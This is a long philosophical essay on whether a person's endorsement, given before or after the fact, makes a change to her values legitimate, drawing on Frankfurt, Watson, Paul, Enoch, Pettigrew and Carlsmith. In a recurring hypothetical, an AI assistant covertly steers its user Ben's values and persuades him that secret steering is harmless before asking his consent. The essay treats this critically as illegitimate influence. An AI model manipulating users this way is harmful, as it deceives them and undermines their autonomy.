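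The critics mostly objected instead that approval after the fact isn't consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, agrees with them. Consent allows someone to do what would otherwise be wrong, so it has to come before the act. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff gives the example of stolen property, whose owner may later approve of the theft but can't turn it into borrowing. Rights would also protect people badly if others could violate them and then wait to see whether the victim approved. On this view, Beth's later thanks can't give the dean the permission he lacked when he hired the psychologists.

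That seems right about permission. Process endorsement could still hold if it treated later approval as evidence that the process was already acceptable, rather than as what made it acceptable. But that evidence would have to be reliable, and Beth would have given the same thanks whether or not the dean had wronged her.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, thinks the critics have confused consent with gratitude. In one of their own examples, a gang knocks a traveller out and so keeps her off a plane that later explodes. She is glad of it in hindsight, but she can still think the gang wronged her and demand compensation, in which case she hasn't consented. Similarly, if a prankster throws someone's bag into a river and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it, the owner can be glad without consenting. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding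 what the other person did, to the point of giving up any claim to compensation, and this doesn't require having wanted it.

So it is better to ask people like Ben whether the company owes them anything than whether they are glad about what happened. Ben would probably answer the second question by thinking about vegetarianism, but to answer the first he has to think about the assistant. Asking about debt therefore helps to separate endorsement of the process from endorsement of the result. It can't prevent self-ratification, because a skilled enough brainwasher could make Ben not mind what was done to him as easily as make him grateful for it.

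Chwang has two answers to this. The first is that people change their minds even when no one has interfered with them, so any theory of consent needs a way to decide which of their opinions counts, and it should surely favour the one from before the brainwashing. He admits that this doesn't cover children who grow up in a cult, because they never had an earlier opinion for the cult to overturn. For them he gives a second answer, which depends on how the consent was caused. Brainwashing produces consent by bypassing a person's rational processes, while the man at the bridge still uses his when he decides whether he minds. Chwang leaves it to others to work out which causes are acceptable in general.

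He also points out that advance consent has the same weakness, because someone could brainwash a person today into agreeing to what will happen to her tomorrow. Approval is therefore suspect whenever the party who needs it has manufactured it. This can happen at any time, though it is easiest after the change.

### "You'll be glad I did it"

The case for later approval is strongest for children, who often have no settled values to consult beforehand. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses a supposedly true story about an old circus clown who said on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. Howard thinks the father was obviously not justified, even if he had correctly predicted his son's gratitude, and it's hard to disagree.

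John Rawls had raised this problem using the example of a psychiatrist whose treatment, such as shock therapy, makes a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. She may come to endorse both the new belief and the treatment, but Rawls thought her endorsement was irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard explains why Rawls might be right. The psychiatrist says the treatment is permissible because the patient will be glad of it, but he can only explain her gladness by saying that he will have treated her. This identifies a cause of her gladness but does not justify the treatment.

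Still, Howard thinks Rawls reaches this conclusion too quickly. Every value has some cause, and parents shape their children's values all the time without permission. If the treatment simply implanted the patient's approval, that approval adds little. But if she approves because of values she developed over time as a result of the treatment, and she can defend those values independently, Howard thinks her approval could count.

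Beth's case is a problem for this distinction because she can defend hard work with arguments that would persuade people who have not been brainwashed. If being able to defend one's values is enough, her thanks count in the dean's favour. If it isn't, then how she acquired her values also matters, and her approval can't settle whether that process was acceptable.

Howard mainly proposes looking at how the person would feel under each option, not only the one the decision-maker prefers. The clown's son will be glad whether or not his father breaks his legs. But if they are broken, his gladness may be an adaptive preference, meaning one that has unconsciously shrunk to fit the choices he has left. There is no such reason to doubt his gladness if his legs are sound, so his father should leave them alone. Howard contrasts this with a hearing mother deciding whether her deaf baby, Stevie, should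 have cochlear implants. Stevie could reasonably be glad either way, so she has to decide on grounds other than his future attitudes.

The worry about adaptive preferences doesn't apply to Beth, because the psychologists took none of her options away. But Howard also offers a stronger principle, on which a decision is justified if the person will reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. The dean's decision clearly fails this test, because Beth would not have regretted it if nobody had brainwashed her. Cara, however, would have regretted going without her treatment, and some adults do wish their parents had made them practise the piano.

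The principle rules out the dean's case because half of it depends on a person whom the process did not produce. As a general test of legitimacy, though, it would be too strict. If Ana had never joined the discussion group, she would still be eating bacon and would probably not regret having missed the group. Howard presents the principle as one way to justify a decision on someone's behalf, so Ana's case is not an objection to it. But a criterion for all influence on values must be more permissive.

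### Leaving out a process's own graduates

A more permissive rule would ignore the people whom a process has changed and ask everyone else. An invented example shows how well this works. Dora is unsure how much she owes to strangers. She could attend a weekly seminar, or go on a ten-day retreat with a charismatic leader and very little sleep, or a campaign group could send her covert messages for several months. Each of these would change her values, along with her opinion of seminars, retreats and covert messages. Here is how Dora at the start, and the person she would become after each process, would score all three out of 100:

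| Who is scoring | Seminar | Retreat | Covert messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora at the start | 80 | 30 | 5 |
| Dora after the seminar | 85 | 25 | 10 |
| Dora after the retreat | 40 | 95 | 35 |
| Dora after the messaging | 45 | 30 | 90 |

The person who comes out of each process approves of it, with scores of 85, 95 and 90. If that approval were enough to make a process legitimate, all three would qualify, and we could not use it to choose between them. Ranking them by score would be worse, because the covert messaging would rank above the seminar.

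If we leave out the score each process gets from its own graduate and average the other three, the seminar gets 55 (from 80, 40 and 45), the retreat about 28 (from 30, 25 and 30) and the messaging about 17 (from 5, 10 and 35). This is the order Dora would have chosen at the start, and probably the one most people would expect. No process has benefited from approval it produced, and we can reach this ranking without saying what is wrong with covert messaging.

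Then two sister retreats open, with different leaders and the same methods. Their graduates score everything exactly as the first retreat's graduate does, but they may judge the first retreat because they are not its graduates. The first retreat's scores are now 30, 25, 30, 95 and 95, which average 55. The seminar has 80, 45 and three scores of 40, and its average falls to 49. The first retreat now ranks above the seminar, although neither has changed and Dora at the start still thinks what she thought before.

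With one sister retreat, the seminar would still have led by 51 to 45, but adding a second reverses the result. The campaign group could do the same thing. If it ran three sister campaigns instead of the retreats, and their graduates gave the same scores as the first campaign's graduates, the covert messaging would average 53 and the seminar 50. Anyone with the money to run one process under several names could therefore get it judged legitimate.

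Counting all the retreats as one process would give them a single vote on the seminar and none on themselves, which would restore the old averages of 55 and 28. But somebody has to decide what makes them the same process. If the criterion is their methods, a retreat's organisers could change its timetable and claim it was different. If the criterion is how their graduates score, people who had reached the same opinions independently would lose their separate votes. The original panel was a choice too. A law degree, a year in a monastery and a spell in the army would each have produced another Dora, with her own opinion of seminars. We can't use the scores to decide who ought to be scoring. Using only the first row would avoid the problem, but only by relying entirely on the earlier self, who has limitations of her own.

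### Do the replies rely on another standard?

The rule about graduates resembles a political principle that the philosopher Bernard Williams called the critical theory principle. Under this principle, people's acceptance of a coercive power's justification for itself doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. For example, a government that controls every school and newspaper can't prove its legitimacy by pointing out how many people believe what the schools and newspapers tell them.

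This explains very well what is wrong with the dean relying on Beth's thanks. It has to be broadened to cover Ben, since nobody coerced him, but the broader version also applies to parents and teachers, who produce much of the approval they later receive. If approval can't count in favour of the influence that produced it, then a good school can't cite its former pupils' opinion in its favour, and Ana's opinion of her discussion group is doubtful too. The same difficulty arises within politics, because any state that runs schools teaches children to accept some of its authority.

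We could relax the principle and discount approval only if it would disappear once the person understood where it came from. That would handle a Ben who is furious when he finds out, but not Beth, who has read the invoices and is still grateful. We could instead discount only approval that came about in the wrong way, but then we need to know which ways are wrong, which was the original question.

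Whether Williams's principle brings in a standard other than endorsement depends on which version we use. The strict version limits whose approval counts, as a court might refuse to hear a witness paid by one side, and sets no requirements for a good process. It relies on a fact about causes that nobody's approval can change, but it assumes little about minds and nothing about which values are right. The relaxed version, which allows what schools do but not what the dean does, needs a theory of good and bad influence.

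Christman's requirement that nothing inhibit self-reflection is part of such a theory. He wrote it for people who fail to resist a process, but it could also apply to people who approve of one. It would cast doubt on the retreat graduate's score of 95 if lack of sleep had left her unable to think clearly about what was happening. It would have much less effect on the messaging, just as it did little about the flattery in Ben's case, because a graduate who now knows all about the messages can reflect on them as long as she likes, and she still gives them 90.

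In Beth's case, the bar covers the brainwashing itself, during which she presumably couldn't reflect at all. It less clearly covers her thanks, which she gives later, when her mind is working normally. Someone could argue that the implanted values inhibit reflection by leading it to a fixed conclusion, but values from any source, including parents, influence the conclusions people reach.

The bar is also a standard other than endorsement. Whether sleeplessness impairs reflection is a question for psychologists, and Dora's approval has no bearing on the answer. If graduates of the retreat insisted that exhaustion clears the mind, anyone who still discounted their scores would be overruling them with a standard they reject. Asking Dora at the start whether she accepts the bar would again let her earlier self decide, and asking someone else would raise the question of who approves that person's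 judgement.

Other replies follow the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that oppression or manipulation can taint a person's reflective judgements as badly as her desires, and that most responses add conditions on how she reflects, such as freedom from distorting factors or an adequate causal history. Chwang's appeal to rational processes is one such condition. Carlsmith discusses another, which he credits to Carl Shulman, that it counts against a method of persuasion if it would have worked whatever its message was. Beth's psychologists could presumably have made her idle instead of industrious, which does look suspicious. But people also grow attached to whatever home town they happen to have, and nobody thinks that sinister, while the egoist novel passes the test because it works through what it says. Carlsmith adds that we usually distrust all-purpose persuasion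 partly because it doesn't reliably lead to the truth, and that this reason doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about values.

The proposal can survive relying on another standard, since a rule about sleep or secrecy is still neutral on eating meat. But it can no longer claim that approval alone separates Ana from Ben. If a rule about reflection or rational processes separates them, it's reasonable to wonder how much approval adds.

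Asking people afterwards whether they endorse a process can still provide evidence against it. Changed people tend to like what changed them, so their disapproval deserves more attention than their approval. But disapproval doesn't always reveal a fault in the process, since a perfectly fair seminar might persuade Dora that seminars are a bad way to form values. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* suggests a sensible way to treat such objections. If the man at the bridge condemns the officer for grabbing him, the original interference was still justified, provided the officer didn't know he would object. Grabbing him again would be wrong. Similarly, Dora's low opinion of the seminar doesn't show that its organisers wronged her, but they should stop trying to change her mind.

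## Does asking people beforehand solve the problem?

If the dean had asked Beth before he hired the psychologists, she would presumably have refused. That refusal would count for more than her later thanks, because nobody would have brainwashed her yet. The main attraction of before-the-fact endorsement, E(s, p), is that the process can't change the state a person starts from, as it can the state she ends up in.

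The tricks that defeat after-the-fact endorsement therefore stop working. Adding a last step that makes a person approve of everything that has happened to her guarantees that she will endorse the process afterwards, but makes her less likely to endorse it beforehand, because she can hear about that step and object to it. Opening sister retreats doesn't help either, since at the start Dora gives the retreat 30 no matter how many graduates it has.

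As Chwang noted, a manipulator can still cheat by working on someone before asking them. Suppose Ben's assistant spends a month persuading him that secret steering is harmless, and only then asks whether it may steer him. Call the persuasion p₁ and the steering p₂. Ben has already become p₁(s) when he says yes to p₂, so E(p₁(s), p₂) is a yes, although E(s, p₁ then p₂) would have been a no. The remedy is to ask about the whole sequence before any of it starts. This is possible for Ben, who could be asked before he first uses the assistant, but not for an upbringing, because a newborn has no opinions to consult.

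### The pill

A thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson challenges the idea further. Emil loves his husband Sam, his friends, his job as a teacher and his mountain bike, and he is happy. Someone offers him a pill that will painlessly replace all these attachments with a passion for reading scientific articles. He would leave Sam, stop teaching and live modestly off his savings, and over his lifetime he would be happier than if he had refused. Nobody is deceiving him about any of this, and he turns down the pill.

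Emil would be delighted with the pill once he had taken it, so the two kinds of endorsement conflict, and most people will side with the Emil who refuses. He doesn't seem to be mistaken about his own good, either. A young man who saves nothing for his old age makes a mistake because the old man will exist and be poor, whatever the young man thinks of him now. But the contented reader will exist only if Emil takes the pill, so refusing it deprives nobody of articles.

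It is less clear that Emil is judging a process. He objects to losing Sam, not to taking a pill, and he might even accept the pill if he heard only that it would alter some of his desires and make him happier. Ben could judge secret steering without knowing its result, but the pill has hardly any features besides its result, so Emil has to know what he would lose. His opinion of the process is then mostly an opinion of the result. The two opinions are easiest to separate for a process like Ana's discussion group, which could have had several outcomes.

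### What a change will be like

Emil knows what he would be giving up, but he knows much less about what he would get. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that no amount of advance information can remove this kind of ignorance. She calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes what she cares about most. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first condition with durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can learn from being told that it smells of dead rats. Becoming a parent is the standard example of an experience that meets both conditions.

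Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts from decision theory. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be and how likely it is, multiplies the two, and picks the option with the best total. Paul borrows Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't tell whether it will delight or frighten her. Someone without children is in the same position about having one, so she has no value to put into the calculation. Paul concludes that if she decides by imagining what parenthood would be like for her, her choice isn't rational, whichever way she chooses.

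Living through something might change a person's answer when no description could. This is awkward for the rule that a description is detailed enough when no further true detail would change her answer.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports several replies, including that people who have looked after a much younger sibling already know a fair amount about parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), argue that similar experiences give partial knowledge, which is often enough to estimate how desirable a new experience would be. They also imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that someone who knows enough about parenthood in advance won't find it transformative, and that someone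 who relies on others' reports isn't choosing by her own values.

The box is also a poor guide to changes of value because the best evidence about what a change is like comes from people whose judgement it may have altered. Emil already knows that everyone who takes the pill is pleased with it, and that doesn't reassure him. Reports from people who have been through a process have all the same faults as the scores of its graduates.

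Still, Paul's argument weakens advance opinions about results more than advance opinions about processes. Ana couldn't know what it would be like to find bacon repellent, but she knew what arguing with people was like. Dora is less able to judge the retreat's process, because she has never spent ten sleepless days with a charismatic leader. She could follow Paul's suggestion and go to find out who she would become. That would be a real endorsement, made in full awareness of her ignorance, but it wouldn't help her choose between two retreats, since both would satisfy her curiosity.

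### Values a person doesn't have yet

Agnes Callard thinks people often have more to go on than curiosity. She uses the term "aspiration" for the process of working towards a value one doesn't yet fully hold. Someone who takes up wine tasting has only what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp" of what she hopes to appreciate, but this gives her a provisional reason to keep tasting, which Callard calls a "proleptic" reason. Callard also sees becoming a parent as less abrupt than Paul does, because many couples spend a long time learning and thinking about it first. If Ana joined her group because she suspected that she had thought too little about animals, she was already on the way to her new values when she agreed to the process.

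Aspiration doesn't cover people who have no such suspicion. Imagine a second Ana, who thinks animal ethics is silly and would have refused any discussion of it. A friend invites the campaigner to dinner, they argue openly and fairly, and Ana becomes a vegetarian. If what she would have said beforehand decides whether the influence was legitimate, the dinner was illegitimate even though the argument was fair. People's values also affect what they notice, so the values that most need improving can be the ones that lead a person to refuse. A student who cares only about grades may never see what curiosity has to offer, and so would turn down the course that might have shown her.

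Blocking such changes can itself be harmful. A society that kept its members away from any pursuit that might change what they cared about would deny them a say in who they became and leave them stuck with their mistakes, even though it would not be manipulating them. People have been wrong about what matters often enough to want room to change their minds, which is roughly how Mill argued for free speech. Anyone who wants that room has reason to grant it to others.

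That argument is stronger against third parties who obstruct someone than against the person herself. When the second Ana declines an invitation, nobody is obstructing her, and she can accept next week. Other people would obstruct her if they enforced her refusal, for instance if a library lent her only books whose effects on her she had approved in advance. So her refusal gives others a reason not to press a change on her, but it doesn't oblige them to shield her from everything that might cause one. For example, the campaigner can come to dinner, provided he changes the subject when she asks him to.

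### People who are torn or mistaken

All this assumes that the earlier self has a settled opinion. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith doubts that most people have one. He is discussing whether a person's present attitudes can determine the right way to idealize her, but his objections apply equally to relying on her endorsement beforehand, which also treats her present attitudes to a process as final.

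One problem is that Dora may be torn. She might favour cool argument on Monday and, after a funeral on Tuesday, think that only strong feeling reveals what people owe one another. Carlsmith suggests that such preferences could depend on the weather, breakfast, or the order in which someone has read certain books. If we ask Dora which mood represents her best, her answer may depend on the same kinds of things. Telling her to reflect until she has made up her mind doesn't help, because she is torn about how to reflect.

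Carlsmith also asks why attitudes about procedures should outrank a person's other attitudes. In his example, Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Both are desires, and it isn't obvious that the second should win just because it is about the first. The objection is weaker when someone else wants to change her. It is up to Harriet whether another person may interfere with her desires, so her opinion of a proposed treatment can settle that question without settling which desire should win.

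The most serious objection is that people can be mistaken about which processes to undergo, which would be impossible if their present attitudes were final. Carlsmith imagines someone cheerfully agreeing to look at whirling pixels that will reprogram him, and others whose favourite way of reflecting would lock in their beliefs before they had learned much. He adds that people criticise their own methods. Someone who learns that a way of reflecting she trusts would make her give up something she cherishes may reasonably turn against the method. Emil reasons in much the same way about the pill. If so, hiding the outcome from people so that they judge only the process removes some of their evidence about whether the process is any good.

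Wrongly agreeing to a change is usually worse than wrongly refusing one. Someone who wrongly turns down a seminar misses something, but the organisers can invite her again, whereas someone who wrongly agrees to the pixels may never again be able to see that it was a mistake. Agreement to a permanent change therefore needs much more checking than refusal.

### Values that come from injustice

The earlier self's values may themselves be adaptive preferences, like the gladness of the clown's son. Jon Elster, who coined the term, gives the example of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, traces the fault in such preferences to covert influence, where the person can't be aware of what really explains the preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised he thought so only because they were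 too high. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone sees that an option is closed and deliberately trains herself to like what remains. She knows why she changed, and Colburn thinks this can support her autonomy.

The hardest example comes from David Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals* (2020). A woman grows up in a very conservative society where wives commonly go hungry so that their husbands can eat more than they need. She prefers to live this way, approves of preferring it, and has no rebellious desire at any level. Enoch argues that her preference is "nonautonomous, even if endorsed", because conditions that violate her rights have shaped it. Her wholehearted endorsement may only show how deep the oppression goes, and he counts this against both Frankfurt's theory and Christman's. Enoch objects to how her preference was formed rather than to its content.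 He says that in a society without such expectations, a woman might autonomously give up food for her husband out of love.

Suppose a health worker invites this woman to a group whose members tend to start caring more about their own health. She says no, because she believes a good wife wouldn't go. Relying on endorsement beforehand means deciding the matter by the values that the injustice produced. Next, someone offers her a pill to remove her hunger pangs and any resentment she might ever feel, and she says yes. She knows exactly what she is doing, so this looks like character planning and would seem to pass Colburn's test. By Enoch's test, her consent is as doubtful as the preference behind it.

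Enoch's criterion also has problems. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, describes a gay man who likes to solve his problems alone. He can't overcome his society's homophobia that way, so he grudgingly joins an activist group, and in time he comes to value collective action more than acting alone. Oppression caused this preference, but the preference still seems to be his own. Pettigrew also suspects that the criterion is circular. Whether a society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are adaptive in the bad way, and for Enoch that depends on whether the society is oppressive. The circularity is a worry for Pettigrew's example of a society that makes women mildly altruistic and men mildly selfish and then gives both the roles they want. It matters less for the hungry wife, since one can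 call her treatment unjust without first deciding whether her preferences are adaptive.

In a later essay, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew looks instead at how pressure works. Holt never wanted children but has one to escape social penalties and a partner's demands. Looking after the child forces Holt to pay attention to it, and games that once seemed dull come to seem like a way to bond. Pettigrew thinks Holt can fully consent to a second child. The pressure forced Holt into contact with a child but then left Holt to decide what to think of it. Someone who became self-denying because her family punished her for wanting things is in a different position, since that pressure left her little room to decide anything.

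That distinction is plausible, and it helps with the hungry wife, whose upbringing left her little freedom. But it concerns how much freedom a process leaves, not whether anyone approves of it. Holt would have rightly rejected the pressure beforehand, but the values it produced can still be trusted.

None of this permits the health worker to change the woman's mind by stealth, because discounting her refusal doesn't mean she has consented. Enoch points out that if someone uses unjust means to replace a bad preference with a good one, the new preference lacks autonomy too.

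### Keeping a way out

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that people facing a transformative choice should take a smaller step that they can reverse, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Applied to influence, this means asking people to approve a kind of process they can leave, rather than a particular outcome. Dora could agree to a seminar she may quit at any time. She wouldn't need to value its conclusions in advance, and she would learn what it was like by attending, which partly answers Paul's objection.

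The repair assumes that people can leave without losing too much. Enoch discusses a woman in a polygamous community who may stay only because she would lose so much by leaving. Her choice can be perfectly rational, but it is little evidence of whether she approves of the community. The repair also assumes that she will still be able to want to leave. Carlsmith describes a machine that produces such bliss that its users regularly come to think time spent in it is the highest good. They are free to leave, but nobody does. Gradual change creates the same difficulty, because a person may approve of each small change before it happens and still end up somewhere she would have refused to go at the start.

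An exit is useless to Emil once the pill has worked, because he will be a contented reader and won't ask for an antidote. A pill that wears off would be a better offer. Emil would spend a month as a reader, get his old attachments back, and then decide while remembering both lives. He would know what the change was like and would judge it by values the pill hadn't given him. This deals with both Paul's objection and self-ratification, as long as his old values really return and the memory of so much happiness doesn't bias him. Very few real processes work this way, since people can't, for example, become parents for a month.

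### Binding the later self

In an advance directive, a person states how others should treat her once she can no longer decide for herself. People with dementia often come to want different things, and since the law doesn't consider them competent to change their directives, someone else has to choose between their earlier and present wishes. Emil could sign a directive requiring his doctor to give him the antidote if anyone ever slips him the pill, whatever Emil says at the time. This leaves the decision to Emil as he is before the pill, so nobody can get his permission by changing him first.

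Following the directive may also require a doctor to hold down a happy man who is begging to be left alone with his journals. The directive assumes that Emil before the pill has authority over this man, an assumption that is harder to accept the more the pill has changed him. Derek Parfit's young Russian socialist, who is due to inherit a fortune, asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if he ever loses his ideals. If she does, it isn't clear why the man who remains should be bound by the wishes of someone who no longer exists.

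Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes weighting the values of a person's past, present and future selves and adding them up. Suppose the old Emil gives his old life 90 out of 100 and the reader's life 20, while the new Emil gives them 30 and 95. With equal weights, the old life wins by 60 to 57.5, and the doctor should administer the antidote. The result depends on the weights, because if the new Emil's values count for 55 per cent, the reader's life wins by about 61 to 57. Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people, and that it needs a common scale for minds that may not share one. The method also favours thorough manipulators, since a stronger pill would raise the new Emil's score for the reader's life.

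Enforcing the directive seems fairer if someone drugged Emil than if he lost interest in teaching after years of honest reading. But anyone who treats the two cases differently must already be able to tell manipulation from growth, so the directive can't be the test that distinguishes them.

### What the person would have said

The last repair replaces the person's actual answer with the one she would give under better conditions. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, accepts such a replacement only if it serves the purpose for which people wanted the real thing. Hypothetical water fails this test because it doesn't quench thirst. Whether hypothetical consent passes depends on why actual consent matters, and Enoch finds two reasons. Consent can protect people from treatment that goes against their deepest commitments, a concern he calls nonalienation. It can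 also respect that some decisions are theirs to make, which he calls sovereignty.

Enoch describes two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion and would have refused it. One is afraid of needles and regards the fear as a nuisance. The other is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to who she is. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the first, but that treating the second would be a kind of assault on her self. One might object that what the patient would have consented to makes no difference, since her reasons for accepting or refusing already settle what the doctor should do. Enoch replies that the doctor needn't share those reasons. A different faith that forbade transfusions would count in the same way, because what matters is that the commitment is hers.

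Sovereignty, by contrast, depends on what a person actually chooses. Enoch's daughter sometimes won't pass him the salt, out of concern for his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but it's his dinner, so if he insists on the salt, it doesn't matter that he would choose otherwise under better conditions.

Hypothetical consent can therefore correct for a passing mood or a missing fact and give some guidance about people who can't be asked, but it can't override an answer someone has given. If an expert claims that a wiser Emil would take the pill, Emil's refusal still stands, and his love for Sam is as deep a commitment as anyone has.

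The hungry wife's refusal stands too, so nobody may force her to attend the group. Asking whether she would consent under better conditions doesn't help much. In the 2017 article, Enoch explains the depth of a commitment by how well it fits a person's higher-order desires. Her commitment fits hers perfectly, so her imagined answer may be the same as her real one. His later work gives a reason to discount those desires, but then the answer must come from a version of her who grew up without the injustice. Someone must decide who that woman is and why her opinion counts, which starts a regress of judges. The health worker should accept the refusal, but she doesn't have to take it as evidence that the group would be bad for the woman, and she can ask again next month.

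## Does every endorsement need another one behind it?

Whoever decides which version of the hungry wife should speak for her needs some authority to decide it, and so does whoever grants that authority. The same problem comes up when a person speaks for herself. Ana approves of her discussion group because she has thought about it, but she learned to think that way partly in the group. If she also has to approve of how she came to approve, the questions never end:

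1. A change in a person's values is legitimate only if she endorses the process that caused it.
2. Her endorsement came from some process of reflection.
3. An endorsement counts only if the process behind it is legitimate too.
4. So she must also endorse that process of reflection.
5. Her second endorsement came from some further reflection, which she must endorse in turn, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of endorsements, so no change in anyone's values is legitimate.

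Most of the trouble comes from step 3. The criterion doesn't include this step, but without something like it, Beth's thanks would make her brainwashing legitimate, because nobody would ask where the thanks came from. So the obvious remedy for circularity leads to the regress. If the approval that a process produces can't justify it, the approval has to come from somewhere else, and that source needs approval as well.

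If hypothetical endorsement is enough, Ana doesn't have to endorse anything infinitely many times. She only has to be the sort of person who would say yes however often someone asked. This solves the problem of running out of time, but it doesn't escape step 6, because the main difficulty is explaining where the endorsements get their authority. Imagine a line of people who each plan to lend ten pounds to the person in front by borrowing it from the person behind. However long the line is, nobody in it has ten pounds unless somebody started with the money. Similarly, if each endorsement gets its authority from the next, it is unclear how any of them has authority.

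### Watson's objection to Frankfurt

The regress entered this debate as an objection to Frankfurt's view that a desire is a person's own when a higher-order desire backs it. Frankfurt had anticipated the objection in 1971, when he wrote that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit and that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stop people from extending it. He thought a person could end the series without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of her desires, because that commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question.

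Watson (1975) objects to Frankfurt's account in *Free Agency*. Frankfurt's "wanton" doesn't care which of his desires moves him, and Watson asks why someone couldn't be a wanton about her second-order desires too. Before her treatment, Cara craves cigarettes and wishes she didn't. That wish is one more desire, so adding it to the conflict doesn't settle it. Higher-order judgements aren't especially trustworthy either, since they are often rationalisations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Watson thinks decisive commitment amounts to refusing to consider desires of a still higher order, which he calls arbitrary.

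His own account replaces the ladder with a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in doing so, not even a little that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would, in a cool and honest moment, put forward as making up a good and defensible life. When people decide what to do, they mostly ask which action is worth doing, not which desire they want to be moved by, so the series of endorsements never begins.

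Watson adds that nobody can step back from all her values at once. She can reject some only by relying on others, and if she gave up every one she would have no point of view left to judge from. Since every judgement relies on something the person isn't judging at that moment, there is good reason to doubt that anyone could do what the regress requires, even with unlimited time.

It doesn't help with Beth, though, because the psychologists supplied her point of view. Watson discusses attitudes that come only from upbringing, such as an aversion to divorce in someone who sees no reason to stay married. In that case, her own judgement disagrees with her upbringing. When the upbringing, or the brainwashing, has supplied the judgement as well, there is no such disagreement for his distinction to identify.

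### The first self

If we trace a person's endorsements back through her life, we reach infancy, when she endorsed nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls this the ab initio problem. If a person's self-government starts from something she could never have reflected on and endorsed, it seems to start from something that isn't her own.

John Stuart Mill's education shows how uncomfortable this can be. His father and Jeremy Bentham trained him in strict rational analysis from an early age. According to *Educating for Autonomy* (Abdullayeva 2020), he came to feel that the habit of analysis was alien to him and fell into a depression. To examine his upbringing rationally, he would have had to use the habit he had come to distrust.

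Robert Noggle's essay *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005) rejects the puzzle's assumption that an authentic part of the self can only grow out of another authentic part. According to Abdullayeva's thesis, Noggle thinks this would require a self that created itself, and so existed before it existed. Children instead begin as what he calls a "sort of chaotic psychological 'soup'", in which fairly stable attitudes and an ability to reflect slowly form. After that, a change preserves authenticity if it grows out of the attitudes the person already has, for instance because she needs to resolve a tension between them. Someone might give up her belief in God because she can't square it with the amount of suffering in the world. Mill later returned to his utilitarianism after finding support for it in his own experience.

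Noggle counts a person's first self as authentic however it was formed, and he accepts the awkward results. Edgar is the son of a crime boss who encouraged his violent impulses and discouraged his sympathy for others. Olivia was raised by a sexist society to want nothing more than to be a housewife. Noggle says that these values are their own, because neither has a better self hidden inside. Brainwashing an adult is different because it destroys an existing self.

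Abdullayeva agrees that nobody creates herself but thinks this verdict is too generous. If Olivia can't resist her wish to be submissive, or even decide to get help with it, having always had it doesn't make her autonomous. Abdullayeva would call a child's first attitudes neither authentic nor inauthentic until the child can form a view of them.

The dispute matters less for judging influence than it seems to. Noggle says we can be outraged at what Edgar's father did while accepting that Edgar's values are Edgar's. The first self gives a person a basis for judgment, but it can't have approved of whatever produced it. So the criterion can begin to apply gradually, as children become able to form opinions of how others treat them. Anyone who wants to criticise what happened before then will need another standard.

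Adults who try to change themselves face a version of the same puzzle, which Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts from Galen Strawson. If someone's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she was already committed to, and if they don't, the change isn't her own doing. Callard answers that the earlier self can depend on the later one as its goal, as a beginner at wine tasting is guided by the taster she hopes to become. But we can also ask where the beginner got that goal.

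### Carlsmith's endless checks

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith runs into the regress while trying to design an idealization procedure good enough to settle what is valuable for a person. Her present attitudes might be mistaken and self-ratification is too easy, so he looks for something in between. At each step, though, he could add another process to check that the step wasn't a mistake, and that process has steps that also need checking.

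Suppose someone tells Carlsmith that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. These copies may not take any step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about that step alone for a thousand years. Carlsmith wonders why the standard isn't a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checking. He compares this to a game in which players try to name the largest number. Wherever he stops, he can ask whether he would still have stopped there if he had thought about it more.

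Carlsmith's objection is harder to dismiss than Watson's. Watson complained that a higher-order desire is only another desire, so someone could answer him by finding a better kind of judge. Carlsmith lets the judges be as good as anyone likes and still finds room for better ones. He objects to treating a procedure's result as what makes something valuable, because any flaw in the procedure then becomes a flaw in the standard. He isn't worried about procedures that people might run with limited time, or about finding one that is better than trusting himself as he is now.

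### Where the series might stop

Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988). By then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he considered a commitment decisive when a person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating. She might be wrong, as with any decision. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention his comparison with someone who checks a sum repeatedly until she settles on an answer. Her decision to stop checking at that point would not seem arbitrary.

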